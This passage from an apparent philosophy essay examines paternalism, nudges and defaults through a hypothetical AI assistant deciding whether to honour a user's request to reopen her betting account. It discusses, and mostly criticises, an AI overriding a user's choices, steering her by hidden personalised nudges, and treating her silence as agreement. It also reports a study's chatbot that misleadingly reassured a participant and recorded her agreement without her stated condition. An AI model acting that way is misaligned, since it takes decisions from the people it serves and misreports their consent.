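Shiffrin objects to replacing Dana's judgment with someone else's, but a defender of idealization can reply that the judgment is Dana's own. That is why Ben-Moshe finds "internal" paternalism, which holds people to the standards of their own true or ideal selves, easier to justify than the "external" kind. For example, the intern who wants to keep Mr. R. on his ventilator can at least cite what Mr. R. once told his wife.

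Ben-Moshe then asks why a patient should resent unwanted treatment any less because his ideal self would want it. To answer this objection, Ben-Moshe tests whether the patient could come to accept the standard by deliberating. If the patient could, Ben-Moshe argues, the paternalist respects the patient's authority over what his own better judgments are. The better-placed self would also approve of deferring to itself.

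That approval shouldn't reassure anyone who accepts Berlin's warning, because it comes from a self that Mr. R. hasn't become and mostly concerns what others may do to the self he is now. "He could come to agree" is also hypothetical, so Dworkin's objection applies to it as much as to "he would agree". Even if passing the test makes interference easier to justify, the interference may still be unjustified. Ben-Moshe himself says that the risks of allowing internal paternalism may outweigh its benefits.

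The test is more convincing as a limit on paternalists. Someone who sincerely believes Mr. R. could reason his way to another view has to leave him able to reason. The intern therefore proposes only to leave the ventilator connected, not to lie to him or frighten him. She also has to give way once he has thought it through, since Ben-Moshe thinks that insisting on the ideal self after that may be a mistake or a bluff. Until then, doctors should keep explaining to others who can hold them to account why they think he could change his mind. Dana's assistant could likewise keep the account closed while they talked, but without telling her scare stories, and it would have to accept her view of herself once she had thought it through. Ben-Moshe thus supports a veto over the inference, but only after a delay.

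Mr. R. can't disconnect the ventilator himself, so his doctors keep him alive against his will for each day of discussion. For Dana, the delay may mean a missed evening. The paternalist also decides when she has deliberated enough, and could always ask for one more conversation.

Ben-Moshe suggests inconsistency as a sign that someone may not be speaking for their ideal self. A Jehovah's Witness might say that he most values obeying God, even if it kills him, and also that he most values seeing his daughter graduate next spring. Similarly, Dana might tell her assistant that she most wants to save for a house and also that she most wants to spend her money as she likes. Pointing this out would help her. But most people have conflicting wants, so the inconsistency can be a reason to ask her which matters more without being a reason to answer for her.

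### Sovereignty and alienation

Enoch thinks Dworkin was right about one of the things we want from consent and wrong about another. He first considers an argument that hypothetical consent never justifies anything. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live, so her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion, and what she would have agreed to seems irrelevant. Enoch replies that she might have agreed out of fear of death, love of her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor needn't know which, because it matters only that she would have agreed.

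He thinks this reply works better when we imagine someone conscious or informed than when we imagine her rational. Asking what a rational person would accept may already mean asking which reasons are good. An assistant can better justify saying "you would agree if you saw your losses" than "you would agree if you were sensible", since the second claim could rest entirely on the assistant's own idea of good sense.

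Enoch compares two patients who refuse a transfusion to show where hypothetical consent matters. One refuses because needles terrify him, and he sees the fear as something to overcome. The other is a Christian Scientist, whose refusal comes from a religious commitment that is part of who she is. Enoch thinks that if both fall unconscious, doctors may treat the anxious patient, but treating the Christian Scientist is still a kind of assault on her self. Neither would have consented if awake, so the difference must lie in how deep the refusal goes. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Enoch explains depth through desires about desires. The anxious patient wants to lose his wish to avoid needles, while the Christian Scientist wants to keep her wish to refuse the transfusion.

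Enoch calls the value at stake here non-alienation, which means being able to live by one's own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve it, because what a person would agree to without her superficial desires reveals those commitments. But autonomy also includes what he calls sovereignty. In his example, his daughter won't pass him the salt at dinner because she is worried about his health. He says he understands the risk, it is his body, and he wants the salt. No deep commitment of his is under threat, but if she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, because he should have the last word on what he puts on his dinner, regardless of what he would have decided under other conditions.

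Dana's account looks much more like the salt than the transfusion. If she disowns her urge to bet, as the anxious patient disowns his fear, an assistant that refuses her does little damage to her deep commitments and may even serve them, but it still makes a decision that is hers to make. If she thinks of betting as one of the pleasures that make her life her own, the assistant wrongs her both by damaging those commitments and by making her decision for her. Sovereignty supports letting her veto the single action without giving a reason.

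Non-alienation is a less dependable ground for a veto. Dana usually knows better than an assistant which desires she stands behind, so her corrections of its inferences deserve a lot of weight. But people can be wrong about themselves, and an assistant might claim to know her deep commitments better than she does. Enoch thinks that a dictatorship whose policies matched everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship, because its people would have no say. An assistant that understood Dana's commitments perfectly but ignored her refusals would likewise give her no say.

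Enoch does not treat sovereignty as absolute either. He leaves open whether saving the anxious patient's life could justify treating him while he is awake and refusing. He also imagines a Christian Scientist who loses his nerve at the point of death and asks for the transfusion. Enoch thinks the doctors should clearly give it to him, though the man's deep commitments forbid it. Enoch allows that the good of staying alive may explain this verdict, so the case does not show that an actual request always beats a deep commitment. It therefore may not support Dana's request in June, because reopening a betting account does her no comparable good.

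Overruling someone may sometimes be justified, but not as a way of respecting her sovereignty. Enoch imagines a composer who insists that an apparent mistake in her score is intentional. Other people might change it anyway out of loyalty to her deeper musical aims, but they can't plausibly say that they are respecting her sovereignty. If the assistant ever keeps Dana's account closed against her will, it should likewise admit that it is overruling her and defend that on other grounds.

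### When a refusal stops counting

Even the strongest defenders of a veto accept that some refusals don't express a decision. John Stuart Mill, who generally opposed interfering with people for their own good, gave the standard example in *On Liberty*. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill would let a bystander seize him. The person doesn't want to fall into the river, so he loses no real liberty. If the bridge is only risky, though, Mill thinks the bystander should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

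The exception is narrow, because an assistant talking with Dana nearly always has time to warn her, and she usually faces a risk rather than a certain harm. In Enoch's version of the bridge, the two people share no language and the interpreter hasn't arrived yet, which suggests that the restraint should last only until the warning can be understood. If Dana doesn't know that her rent is due, the assistant may hold back for as long as it takes to tell her. After that, it can no longer discount her refusal on the grounds of ignorance.

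Joel Feinberg turned Mill's exceptions into a general test in a 1971 article and later in his book *Harm to Self*. He would allow interference only when a person's choice wasn't voluntary enough to be hers, or when someone needed time to find out whether it was. Ben-Moshe quotes a list of things that make a choice less voluntary, including compulsion, misinformation, excitement, clouded judgment and defective reasoning. Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree and required more of it as the harm became graver and harder to reverse. So Dana's word might be enough to reopen the account for a £5 bet, while an order to stake her savings at two in the morning could justify a pause.

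Feinberg's article describes a patient who wants a drug that his doctor thinks will harm him. If the patient denies that it is harmful, the disagreement is about a medical fact, and the doctor is the better judge. But the patient may accept that the drug is harmful and say the pleasure is worth it. Then the doctor has no fact to correct, and Feinberg's test is only whether the patient is choosing voluntarily. Dana is in this position once she has read her year's losses and still wants to bet.

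Ben-Moshe would extend Feinberg's category to choices that fall short of what a person's true or ideal self would choose, on the ground that such choices are not fully her own. This would remove most of the protection, because nearly everyone's choices fall short of their ideal self's. Nearly any refusal could then count as less than voluntary, and the assistant would again be asking what a better Dana would want. Feinberg's test protects her only if it depends on how she reached her decision and not on how wise the decision is. In discussing competence, Groll similarly argues that if making poor choices were enough to show a defective will, Bob would be no different from Carl.

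Incapacity also varies with the decision. Dana might be too drunk at midnight to judge a bet but still able to choose what to eat. Even when her refusal isn't authoritative, it still matters, as Carl's does. Groll notes that treatments such as dialysis need a patient's continuing cooperation, so forcing one on someone who resists can do more harm than good. Similarly, if an assistant overrules Dana when she is drunk and furious, she may stop telling it anything.

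A person under coercion may type an instruction that expresses someone else's will. If a man Dana owes money to stands over her and makes her type "reopen it anyway", an assistant that complies is obeying him. Ignoring the message might protect her authority over the account if the assistant had evidence of the threat. But it will seldom have any, and asking her about it in front of him could put her in danger.

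Addiction is a harder case because the compulsion comes from within Dana and varies in strength. A strong craving at two in the morning might make her request close to involuntary, though she can decide quite freely about her account over lunch. Frankfurt distinguished an addict who wishes he didn't want the drug from one who is content to want it, and only the reluctant addict resembles Enoch's anxious patient. Even the reluctant addict keeps a claim to sovereignty. A diagnosis of gambling addiction would give the assistant a reason to delay a request that looks driven by craving, but it wouldn't show that Dana can never refuse the assistant's help.

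Manipulation can undermine a person's agreement with an AI as well as her objections to it. If a bookmaker's messages have manipulated Dana into asking for the account, her request may not be fully voluntary. But if the assistant has worn her down with months of remarks until she stops asking, her silence is no more voluntary. If the assistant discounts her choices because of the bookmaker's influence, it also has to discount her agreement because of its own.

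In all these cases, someone has to judge whether the exception applies. Carl at least has a surrogate who is not his doctor. Dana's assistant might decide that her refusal is void and then act on its own estimate of what she wants, with nobody else involved. She would then have to persuade it that she was competent before her refusal counted, which a veto is supposed to spare her. A short, fixed pause avoids most of the difficulty. If the assistant suspects that she is drunk or overcome by a craving, it can hold the request until morning and then do as she says, without deciding whether its suspicion was right.

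## The case for steering with a right to opt out

An assistant that holds Dana's request until morning is already steering her. She gets her account if she still wants it then, but some people in her position will have lost interest. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended this kind of influence in *Nudge* (2008) and called their position libertarian paternalism. It is paternalistic because it tries to improve people's lives by influencing what they choose, and libertarian because they stay free to choose otherwise. For Dana, this might mean that the account stays closed unless she confirms that she wants it.

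Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something at the front of the counter. According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), Thaler and Sunstein call it incoherent for her to try to stay neutral by giving customers what they would choose on their own, because what they would choose depends on the display. Since she will influence them anyway, she may as well do it in a way that leaves them better off. In *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, Sunstein argues more generally that choice architecture, the setting in which people choose, can't be avoided, and that even the weather nudges people.

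Dana's assistant is often in the director's position. If she asks what she could do on Saturday, it has to put something first. If she asks how her betting has gone, it has to start with either her total losses or her one big win. But the argument is weaker when she has asked for something specific. The cafeteria's customers haven't ordered anything when the director arranges the counter. Dana, however, has told the assistant to reopen her account, and it could just do that. If it asks her to confirm first, it needs a better reason than that every choice has to be presented in some way.

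Thaler and Sunstein say a nudge should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". This standard is supposed to stop planners from imposing their own tastes. But the same person might judge differently a few months later or with better information, and much of the argument about nudging is over which judgment counts.

### Better off by whose judgment?

The economist Robert Sugden argued that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of the phrase "as judged by themselves". *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden 2016) describes one reading, in which people's own judgments are those they would reach with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. A planner can attribute these idealized preferences to people who would be surprised to hear of them. Sugden imagines Bill, who has eaten a high-fat diet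 for years and thinks he eats sensibly. Experts may know that the diet is bad for his heart, but Bill doesn't judge it to be a mistake.

On the other reading, the person admits that he is giving in to temptation. Thaler noticed his dinner guests filling up on cashew nuts and took the bowl to the kitchen, and they thanked him. They could still have gone to the kitchen for more, so he left their options open, and they evidently wanted to stop eating. Sugden agrees that this nudge made the guests better off as judged by themselves, but he thinks such cases are much rarer than Thaler and Sunstein suppose.

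To show why, he imagines asking Jane, who is seriously overweight, why she keeps choosing cake over fruit when she knows what dieticians advise. She might say she can't resist. But she might also say that she loves cake and doesn't want to live to a great age, that she will eat better when she is older, that her thin grandparents died young anyway, or that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions. Some of these answers may be rationalizations, but only in the first does Jane say she has failed by her own standards.

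Dana's January message was an admission of this kind. If in June she says that she just feels like a bet, the assistant can claim only that in January she judged herself better off with the account closed, or that she would now if she thought it over.

Sunstein (2017) replied in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, and a journal published the exchange in 2018. He said that he and Thaler embraced a mild paternalism, and that the phrase "as judged by themselves" was meant to constrain it by making planners respect people's own ends. He gave examples of people who have clear goals but need some help. Edna wants to join her university's pension plan but never gets around to it, and is glad when the university enrolls her automatically. Ted wants to stop smoking and succeeds after the government puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets. Sunstein thinks many people are like Ted. In his online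 survey of about 200 people, 70 percent said they had some issue of self-control, large or small.

Sugden (2017), in a reply also called *Better off, as judged by themselves*, objected that this question set the bar very low. The question also nudged people by first telling them that many others believe they have such an issue. He thought it would be better to count the people who use devices to restrain themselves, such as the "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock their own accounts for a fixed period. According to a news report he cites, customers of a British bookmaker with 2.7 million online users were locking about 3,000 accounts a week. That would be at most just under 6 percent of users in a year, assuming nobody locked an account twice. So many people have done what Dana did in January, but a bookmaker or an assistant still couldn't assume that any particular customer wants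 to be held back.

The phrase helps least when the nudge determines what people think of the result. In one of Sunstein's examples, Mary is happy with a cheap health plan if that is her default, and would be just as happy with an expensive one if it were the default. Thomas, who is seriously ill, agrees to an operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Either way he will think he chose well, so the doctor can't use his judgment to decide which advice to give. Sunstein accepts this, and says that in such cases planners have to ask directly which outcome is better for people, or look at what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. He adds that the test still rules out nudges whose results people dislike.

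Sugden doubts that even Thomas's approval is secure, because it may depend on how the options were described to him. Just before the operation, Thomas might look at a medical website that frames the risks the other way and wish he had refused.

The same could be true of Dana. Suppose the account stays closed unless she confirms, she never does, and in August she says she is content. If the assistant had reopened the account in June, she might have been just as content, so her contentment doesn't show that the assistant chose the right default.

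It would help if there were a fact about what Thomas or Dana would choose without any errors, but Infante and colleagues argue that nobody is entitled to assume there is one. They say many behavioral economists treat a person as an inner rational agent, with stable and consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them, and then try to "purify" the preferences by removing the distortions. In one experiment they describe, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. The median was $7.12 among students who were given the mug and then asked what they would sell it for. It seems irrational to care so much about how the question is put, but that doesn't tell us which price was the mistake, and there may be no true price to recover.

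Infante and colleagues develop the point with a character called SuperReasoner, who is like an ordinary man, Joe, except that he has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. Joe chooses whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how it would affect his health. If those facts don't settle which is better, he can also take whichever is in front without making an error. In that case, the cafeteria director could not work out which to put in front by correcting all of Joe's mistakes.

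Defenders of purification usually reply that they don't need to believe in an inner agent. Under the critique, many ordinary mistakes also still count as mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who overpays for identical electricity has probably made one, and an assistant could tell Dana that she has misread the odds without any theory of her inner self. But the assistant can't assume that an error-free Dana would have a definite view on whether a few evenings of betting a month are worth the money. If she wouldn't, a default that keeps the account closed may create a preference she didn't have. Defenders of steering could still argue that the default is better for her, but they would no longer be appealing to her own judgment.

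### Choice engines

Sunstein has since extended his position to AI. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein 2024) defines a "choice engine" as a tool, usually online, that uses information about a person to recommend what she ought to choose. A simple one might list laptops that match a buyer's preferred price, weight and battery life. A more ambitious one would also correct for things the buyer tends to neglect, especially the future. Sunstein cites research on car buyers who were willing to pay only 16 to 39 cents more for a car to save a dollar in later fuel costs. A choice engine could include those costs in its ranking and still let people buy whatever car they liked.

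His best argument for using AI is that the same nudge affects people very differently. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks can make people without self-control problems drink less, but have much less effect on people who have them. People in one large sample said they would pay about $1 on average to avoid seeing the warnings. Automatic enrollment may also do nothing for people who would have joined anyway, and harm people who would be better off outside the plan but never get around to leaving.

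An AI that knew who needed help could leave everyone else alone. It might ask Dana to confirm before reopening her account, but not bother her neighbor, who bets £5 on one horse race a year. This would be better than treating them alike, but the AI would have to draw conclusions about Dana from her records, which she may not want.

Sunstein also distinguishes moderately from highly paternalistic choice engines. A moderately paternalistic one puts obstacles in the way of choices it classifies as bad, such as extra information, an "are you sure?" prompt, or several more clicks. A highly paternalistic one forbids those choices or makes them extremely difficult. Dana can opt out under the moderate version, but there is no clear point at which added clicks amount to a refusal. Sunstein calls obstacles that help people "light patterns", as opposed to the "dark patterns" companies use to steer customers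 into, for example, costly subscriptions. But getting through six screens is the same work in either case, and whether the pattern is light depends on whether the designer is right about what is good for the user.

One of his suggestions uses an idealized preference to set the default. A choice engine could start each user with a very simple or very detailed version, depending on what the AI thinks she would choose if she were informed and unbiased. Little is at stake in that choice, and anyone who dislikes the result can presumably ask for the other version. Dana would have much more reason to want to know if an assistant used the same method to decide whether her betting account should be open.

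Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026) presents choice engines as a way to promote liberal goals, because they can help people overcome ignorance and bias while preserving their autonomy. He accepts that the engines could have biases of their own and that companies could use them to exploit customers, so he wants legal safeguards. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. If Dana's assistant is nearly always right, she may stop wanting to overrule it, even though she still can. That would be reasonable when she is buying a refrigerator, but it is more worrying when she is deciding how to spend her evenings, because she might want to work out the answer for herself.

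The legal scholar Karen Yeung is more worried about whether people can notice and refuse this kind of steering. In *Hypernudge*, Yeung (2016) compares a speed hump, which is fixed and the same for every driver, with Google Maps, which gives each driver directions based on live data and reroutes her if she ignores them. She uses "hypernudge" for nudges that software personalizes and continually updates, by means mostly hidden from the people it steers. A company can apply one to millions of people at once.

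An assistant could try to steer Dana away from betting by warning her about her losses. If she dismissed the warning, it might mention her savings for a house the next day, then suggest a film on the evening she usually bets, and keep using whatever worked. It would learn more about how to persuade her each time she refused, so being able to dismiss each message would do her little good. She would need to tell the assistant to stop trying to talk her out of betting, and she would first have to realize that the film suggestion was part of that effort.

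Sunstein uses satellite navigation too, as an example of harmless paternalism. The driver sets the destination, and the device finds the route better than she could. Sugden objects that if this is paternalism, then so is hiring a mechanic or a gardener, and the word no longer means anything useful. Drivers generally accept a new route because they entered the destination themselves. Yeung is mainly concerned with companies that choose the destination to suit their own business. Dana gave her assistant one destination in January and a different one in June. If it keeps directing her back to the first, it isn't just helping her get where she wants to go.

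Yeung doubts that consent given at sign-up would solve the problem. She cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies people accept online would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that people who agree to share their data haven't agreed to be deceived. A cafeteria could put up a sign saying that it put the healthy food at the front to get more customers to choose it. Yeung thinks this might make the nudge honest, but would probably also change how well it works. She quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who says that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". Researchers have tested whether this holds for defaults.

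### Does an opt-out work as a veto?

Dana has a veto if the assistant asks whether she is sure and opens the account when she says yes. But an opt-out protects only people who act. They have to know about the default, be able to refuse it easily, and have a strong enough opinion to bother. Some of the best evidence on whether people meet these conditions comes from trials of advance directive forms.

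In a trial published in 2013, the physician Scott Halpern and his colleagues gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three forms. One had care aimed at comfort already selected, another had care aimed at extending life already selected, and the third had nothing selected. All the patients could choose whatever they liked. In a larger trial, published in 2020, Halpern's team randomly assigned 515 patients to the same three kinds of form, and 264 of them returned valid directives. The table shows the share of patients completing each form who chose comfort care.

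| What the form had selected | 2013 trial | 2020 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 77% | 63.5% |
| Nothing | 61% | 49.5% |
| Life-extending care | 43% | 37.5% |

The opt-out clearly worked for many of these patients. In the first trial, 43 percent of those whose form had life-extending care preselected chose comfort care instead. But the default also made a large difference. If nobody chose an option just to defy the form, about 34 in every 100 patients would have chosen comfort care only if it was the default. They make up about 34 of every 77 patients who left comfort care selected. These patients hadn't refused comfort care, but it would be misleading to say that they had decided on it.

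In the larger trial, patients given a form with either default didn't spend clearly fewer days out of the hospital than patients given the blank form. This is reassuring about harm, but it doesn't show whether patients got the care they wanted.

*Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of 179 cancer patients in China, found a similar pattern for particular treatments. Patients were least likely to accept treatments such as resuscitation, ventilation and chemotherapy when the default was comfort care, and most likely when it was extending life. The order of the options did not affect those choices, although it did affect choices about palliative care. This suggests that an assistant may influence Dana more by preselecting an answer than by listing it first.

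George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in "Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged", tested whether defaults work when people know about them. They asked several hundred people to complete a hypothetical advance directive with some answers already selected. They told some participants about the defaults beforehand and others afterwards, and gave them a chance to change their answers. The defaults still affected what participants chose.

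This means the assistant could tell Dana that it was steering her without making the default useless. But if people who know about a default still follow it, Dana's leaving hers alone won't show that she agrees with it, so disclosure doesn't turn an opt-out into a full veto. She might take the default as sensible advice, or have no settled view and go along with whatever is there. Loewenstein's participants also knew that nobody would act on their answers, so they had less reason to check them than Halpern's patients did.

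Researchers disagree about how much nudges influence people in general. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to medium. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies were more likely to be published if the nudge worked. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data with a stronger correction for that bias and estimated an average effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. Effects varied a great deal, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

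These averages combine reminders, labels, defaults and much else, so they are a poor guide to any particular default. Mertens and colleagues found larger effects for changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, than for nudges that provide information. Halpern's trials are better evidence about defaults on medical forms, however the wider dispute turns out. The dispute still matters to the argument for steering, because a default that hardly influences anyone isn't much help, though it threatens nobody's autonomy. A default may do a lot of good if it influences many people, but we can then infer less about what they want when they don't opt out.

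People's attitudes to steering depend partly on who does it. In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) asked 403 Americans to imagine that a person had swayed their vote for mayor, and 428 to imagine that a smartphone app recommended by a local health center had got them to eat better. Respondents rated how objectionable, manipulative and welcome the influence was. They minded it less when it came with reasons and when it came from a source they had "preauthorized", meaning a close friend who shared their worldview or a center whose mission matched their interests. In a follow-up with 382 respondents, a shared worldview mattered at least as much as familiarity.

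In the eating scenario, trust could make up for a lack of reasons. One version of the app flashed subliminal images of healthy food, and another texted users reasons for eating well. Respondents found subliminal images from a trusted center somewhat less objectionable, and more welcome, than reasons from a center they didn't know.

This doesn't show that people would accept hidden steering from an assistant they trusted. "Preauthorized" here didn't mean that anyone had given permission. The respondents were also judging a story that told them about the images, whereas someone using such an app might never find out about them. Niker and colleagues suggest that people examine information less skeptically when it comes from a source they have preauthorized. If so, Dana is least likely to use an opt-out with the assistant she trusts most. That may be fine if it deserves her trust, but her never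 objecting isn't evidence that it does.

### What an unused opt-out shows

Suppose the assistant tells Dana in June that her betting account will stay closed unless she says "open it", and she says nothing all summer. She may agree that she is better off without it, but she may also have forgotten, put off the decision, or assumed that the assistant knows best. Or she may not want to decide at all. In *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, Sunstein points out that some people choose not to choose, and will even pay someone else to do it for them. If Dana has told the assistant to deal with the account because she would rather not think about it, making her decide every month would itself be paternalistic. Her silence would then show that she agreed to let the assistant decide, but not that she agreed with its decision.

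Without an instruction like that, her silence shows at most that she doesn't object enough to opt out. The harder it is to opt out, the less her silence shows. If she only has to say two words, and she remembers that she can, she probably doesn't object strongly. If she has to phone an office during working hours, she could object strongly and still not get around to it. If she doesn't know about the default, her silence shows nothing. Some of Yang's participants sent the altered letter even though they still meant to cancel.

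As Elster's test implies, Dana's contentment is better evidence if she is free to open the account. The evidence would be better still if the account had been open for a month and she hadn't used it. The assistant can also ask her directly, with neither answer preselected, as on Halpern's blank form. The wording of the question might still influence her, but she would have to answer, and the assistant would no longer have to guess what her silence meant.

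## The case for idealizing only as far as the person agrees

The assistant could work out what it thinks Dana would want on reflection, explain that to her, and act on it only if she agrees. If she says no or doesn't answer, it would do what she originally asked, so it wouldn't have to guess what her silence means. If she says nothing, this rule would reopen her betting account, whereas an opt-out would keep it closed.

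### A rule for friends

Yudkowsky proposes a similar rule for people. He thinks a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at this and too inclined to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the helper should accept that. He also thinks we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow someone's wishes while that person protests. He accepts that society makes exceptions, such as for parents and children.

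A friend who predicts that Fred would agree, and acts without asking him, may never find out if the prediction was wrong. Requiring Fred's endorsement means the friend has to ask first.

Yudkowsky doesn't think the rule carries over unchanged to AI. He imagines a genie that tries to explain why Fred's wish is dangerous, but grants it when Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back. He thinks giving Fred such a genie would be little better than shooting him. This is a good reason for a powerful system to refuse some requests, but it doesn't show that the system may do something else in Fred's name. Reopening a betting account is also far less dangerous than granting a fatal wish. Yudkowsky's reasons for the human rule still partly apply to Dana's assistant, because it can misjudge what she would want and its developer may have trained it to be protective.

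Yudkowsky also suggests that distant idealizations should be used more readily to prevent outcomes than to bring them about. Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves would probably attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Ruling out one narrow outcome takes less influence than bringing one about, so he would demand much less certainty before acting on a prohibition than before acting on a positive instruction.

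Yudkowsky wrote this about an AI acting for humanity as a whole. Later in the same essay, he decided that such rules might not belong in the AI's initial design because they could make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to correct. Unlike ordinary advice, his warnings can also stop people who disagree with them. Someone who requires endorsement can accept only a weaker version, in which the AI may warn Dana but not stop her based on a guess about what a much wiser Dana would think.

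Yudkowsky adds that our wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Before the AI asks what an idealized Fred would want, it should ask whether Fred wants a given desire to count. Dana might want her assistant to consider her plan to save for a house, but not the guilt she feels because her father disapproved of gambling. Yudkowsky's AI would predict her answer, but an assistant that talks to her every day can ask her. If she says no, she vetoes that method of idealizing her before it produces any conclusions.

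### Helping people form a standard

People often can't state their standards on demand, so an assistant may have to help them. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a way to do this with 30 people. In the first of two experiments, 21 participants watched a simulated farmer collect apples and garbage on a small grid shared with three others, each with their own orchard. They had to decide when the farmer was behaving respectfully.

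The system sorted recordings of the farmer into groups and picked a typical one from each, so that participants saw a wide range of behavior. Participants said whether the farmer's behavior in each recording was respectful and why. A language model then guessed which features they were relying on, such as whether the farmer stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others they might consider. Participants responded to these suggestions and could revise their definition of respectful behavior.

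Once they said their view was settled, the system looked for the recording whose label it was least sure of. It estimated the probability p₁ that a recording was respectful by the participant's standard, and the probability p₀ that it was not, and calculated its uncertainty as

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|.

U is 0.9 if the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, but only 0.1 if they are 0.95 and 0.05. The system asked about the recording with the highest U. The full method repeats this until U is low enough, though in the experiments it did so only once. The language model then used the whole conversation to judge new recordings.

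Participants then labeled more recordings themselves to test the model. Its balanced accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective discussion. Random guessing would score 50 percent. In the second experiment, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when it would harm someone either way, and the discussion raised accuracy from 53 to 65 percent. But a simple neural network trained on 30 of each person's decisions reached 79 percent, so conversation isn't always the most accurate way to learn someone's standard, even if it needs fewer examples.

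Participants' standards differed widely, which is a reason to ask each person. One participant in the first experiment cared only about whether the farmer stayed in its own area, while three others each used seven features.

It is harder to say whether the discussion uncovered people's standards or changed them. Blair and colleagues report that the model's suggestions led several participants to revise their definition of respect. Participants labeled the test recordings after the discussion, so the model may have predicted their labels better partly because it had influenced their standards.

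Even with the discussion, the model was wrong about a third of the time. It was built on GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably do better, but a person can endorse a standard without endorsing every application of it. Dana might agree that the assistant should discourage her from betting when she is upset, but she would still need to be able to tell it that she isn't upset tonight.

### Judging which values are wiser

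In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) wanted to find values for training a model that many people would use. They criticize Yudkowsky's proposal for treating people as black boxes whose wishes an AI has to simulate. They propose instead that people write down their values and judge for themselves which are wiser.

They tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT, such as how to get a ten-year-old to do his homework, and told a chatbot what the answer should take into account. If participants replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then drafted a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Participants could edit the card until they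 were satisfied.

Participants next read three AI-generated stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The paper defines becoming wiser as adopting a new value that clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with other things that matter, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that situation. For example, a parent who valued discipline might realize that she really wanted her child to achieve things, and that curiosity would help more with that. Participants judged this a gain in wisdom, but did not think the same about moving between curiosity and a healthy family environment, which are good for different reasons.

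The researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one when most participants who judged the move agreed that it was a gain. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for web pages, which gives a value a high rank if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values.

Afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants felt the process had represented them well. The researchers also showed each participant their own value ranked between one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89 percent said the ranking was fair. An appendix treats this as evidence that people endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. But someone can think a vote was fair and still disagree with the result, so calling the ranking fair is weaker than the endorsement Dana would have to give.

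The published transcript of one interview shows how a system can record agreement too easily. A participant said abortion was murder, and the chatbot later drafted a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot told her the card was about her own values and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone. This was misleading, since the purpose was to find values for a shared model. She objected again, and it repeated the explanation. When she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", it thanked her and submitted the card. The transcript doesn't show that it added her condition.

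An assistant could still use the stories. It might tell Dana about someone who gave up betting after realizing that what she enjoyed was going out with friends, and ask whether that sounded like progress. Dana might recognize herself, or she might say she enjoys the betting and can do without the friends. Her answer would have to decide the matter, even if many other people thought the woman in the story had become wiser.

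*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) builds on the moral graph. It proposes that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which give values enough structure to distinguish them from passing wants and to show why one value improves on another. One proposed use is an assistant that helps people clarify their values and act on them. If a user says she wants to live healthily, the assistant might find out whether she cares about energy and enjoyment before trying to improve her test results. She could also inspect and dispute its description of her values.

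This would help Dana explain what she wants from betting, but the structure could also determine her answer in advance. The paper lists tastes, along with fads and addictions, as things to separate from values. If the assistant classifies Dana's enjoyment of betting as a taste, it may leave that enjoyment out of her values before she can object. Edelman and colleagues call the approach "still mostly theoretical" and leave open how to tell whether an AI is giving someone moral help or subtly manipulating her.

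### When explaining becomes persuading

Manipulation is the most serious risk of a rule based on endorsement, because the assistant can act as soon as it gets Dana to say yes. Edelman and colleagues point out that after a long conversation, it is hard to tell what users would have said on their own from suggestions they merely accepted. They make this criticism of systems that store values as plain text, but it applies to any method that relies on conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues also acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants.

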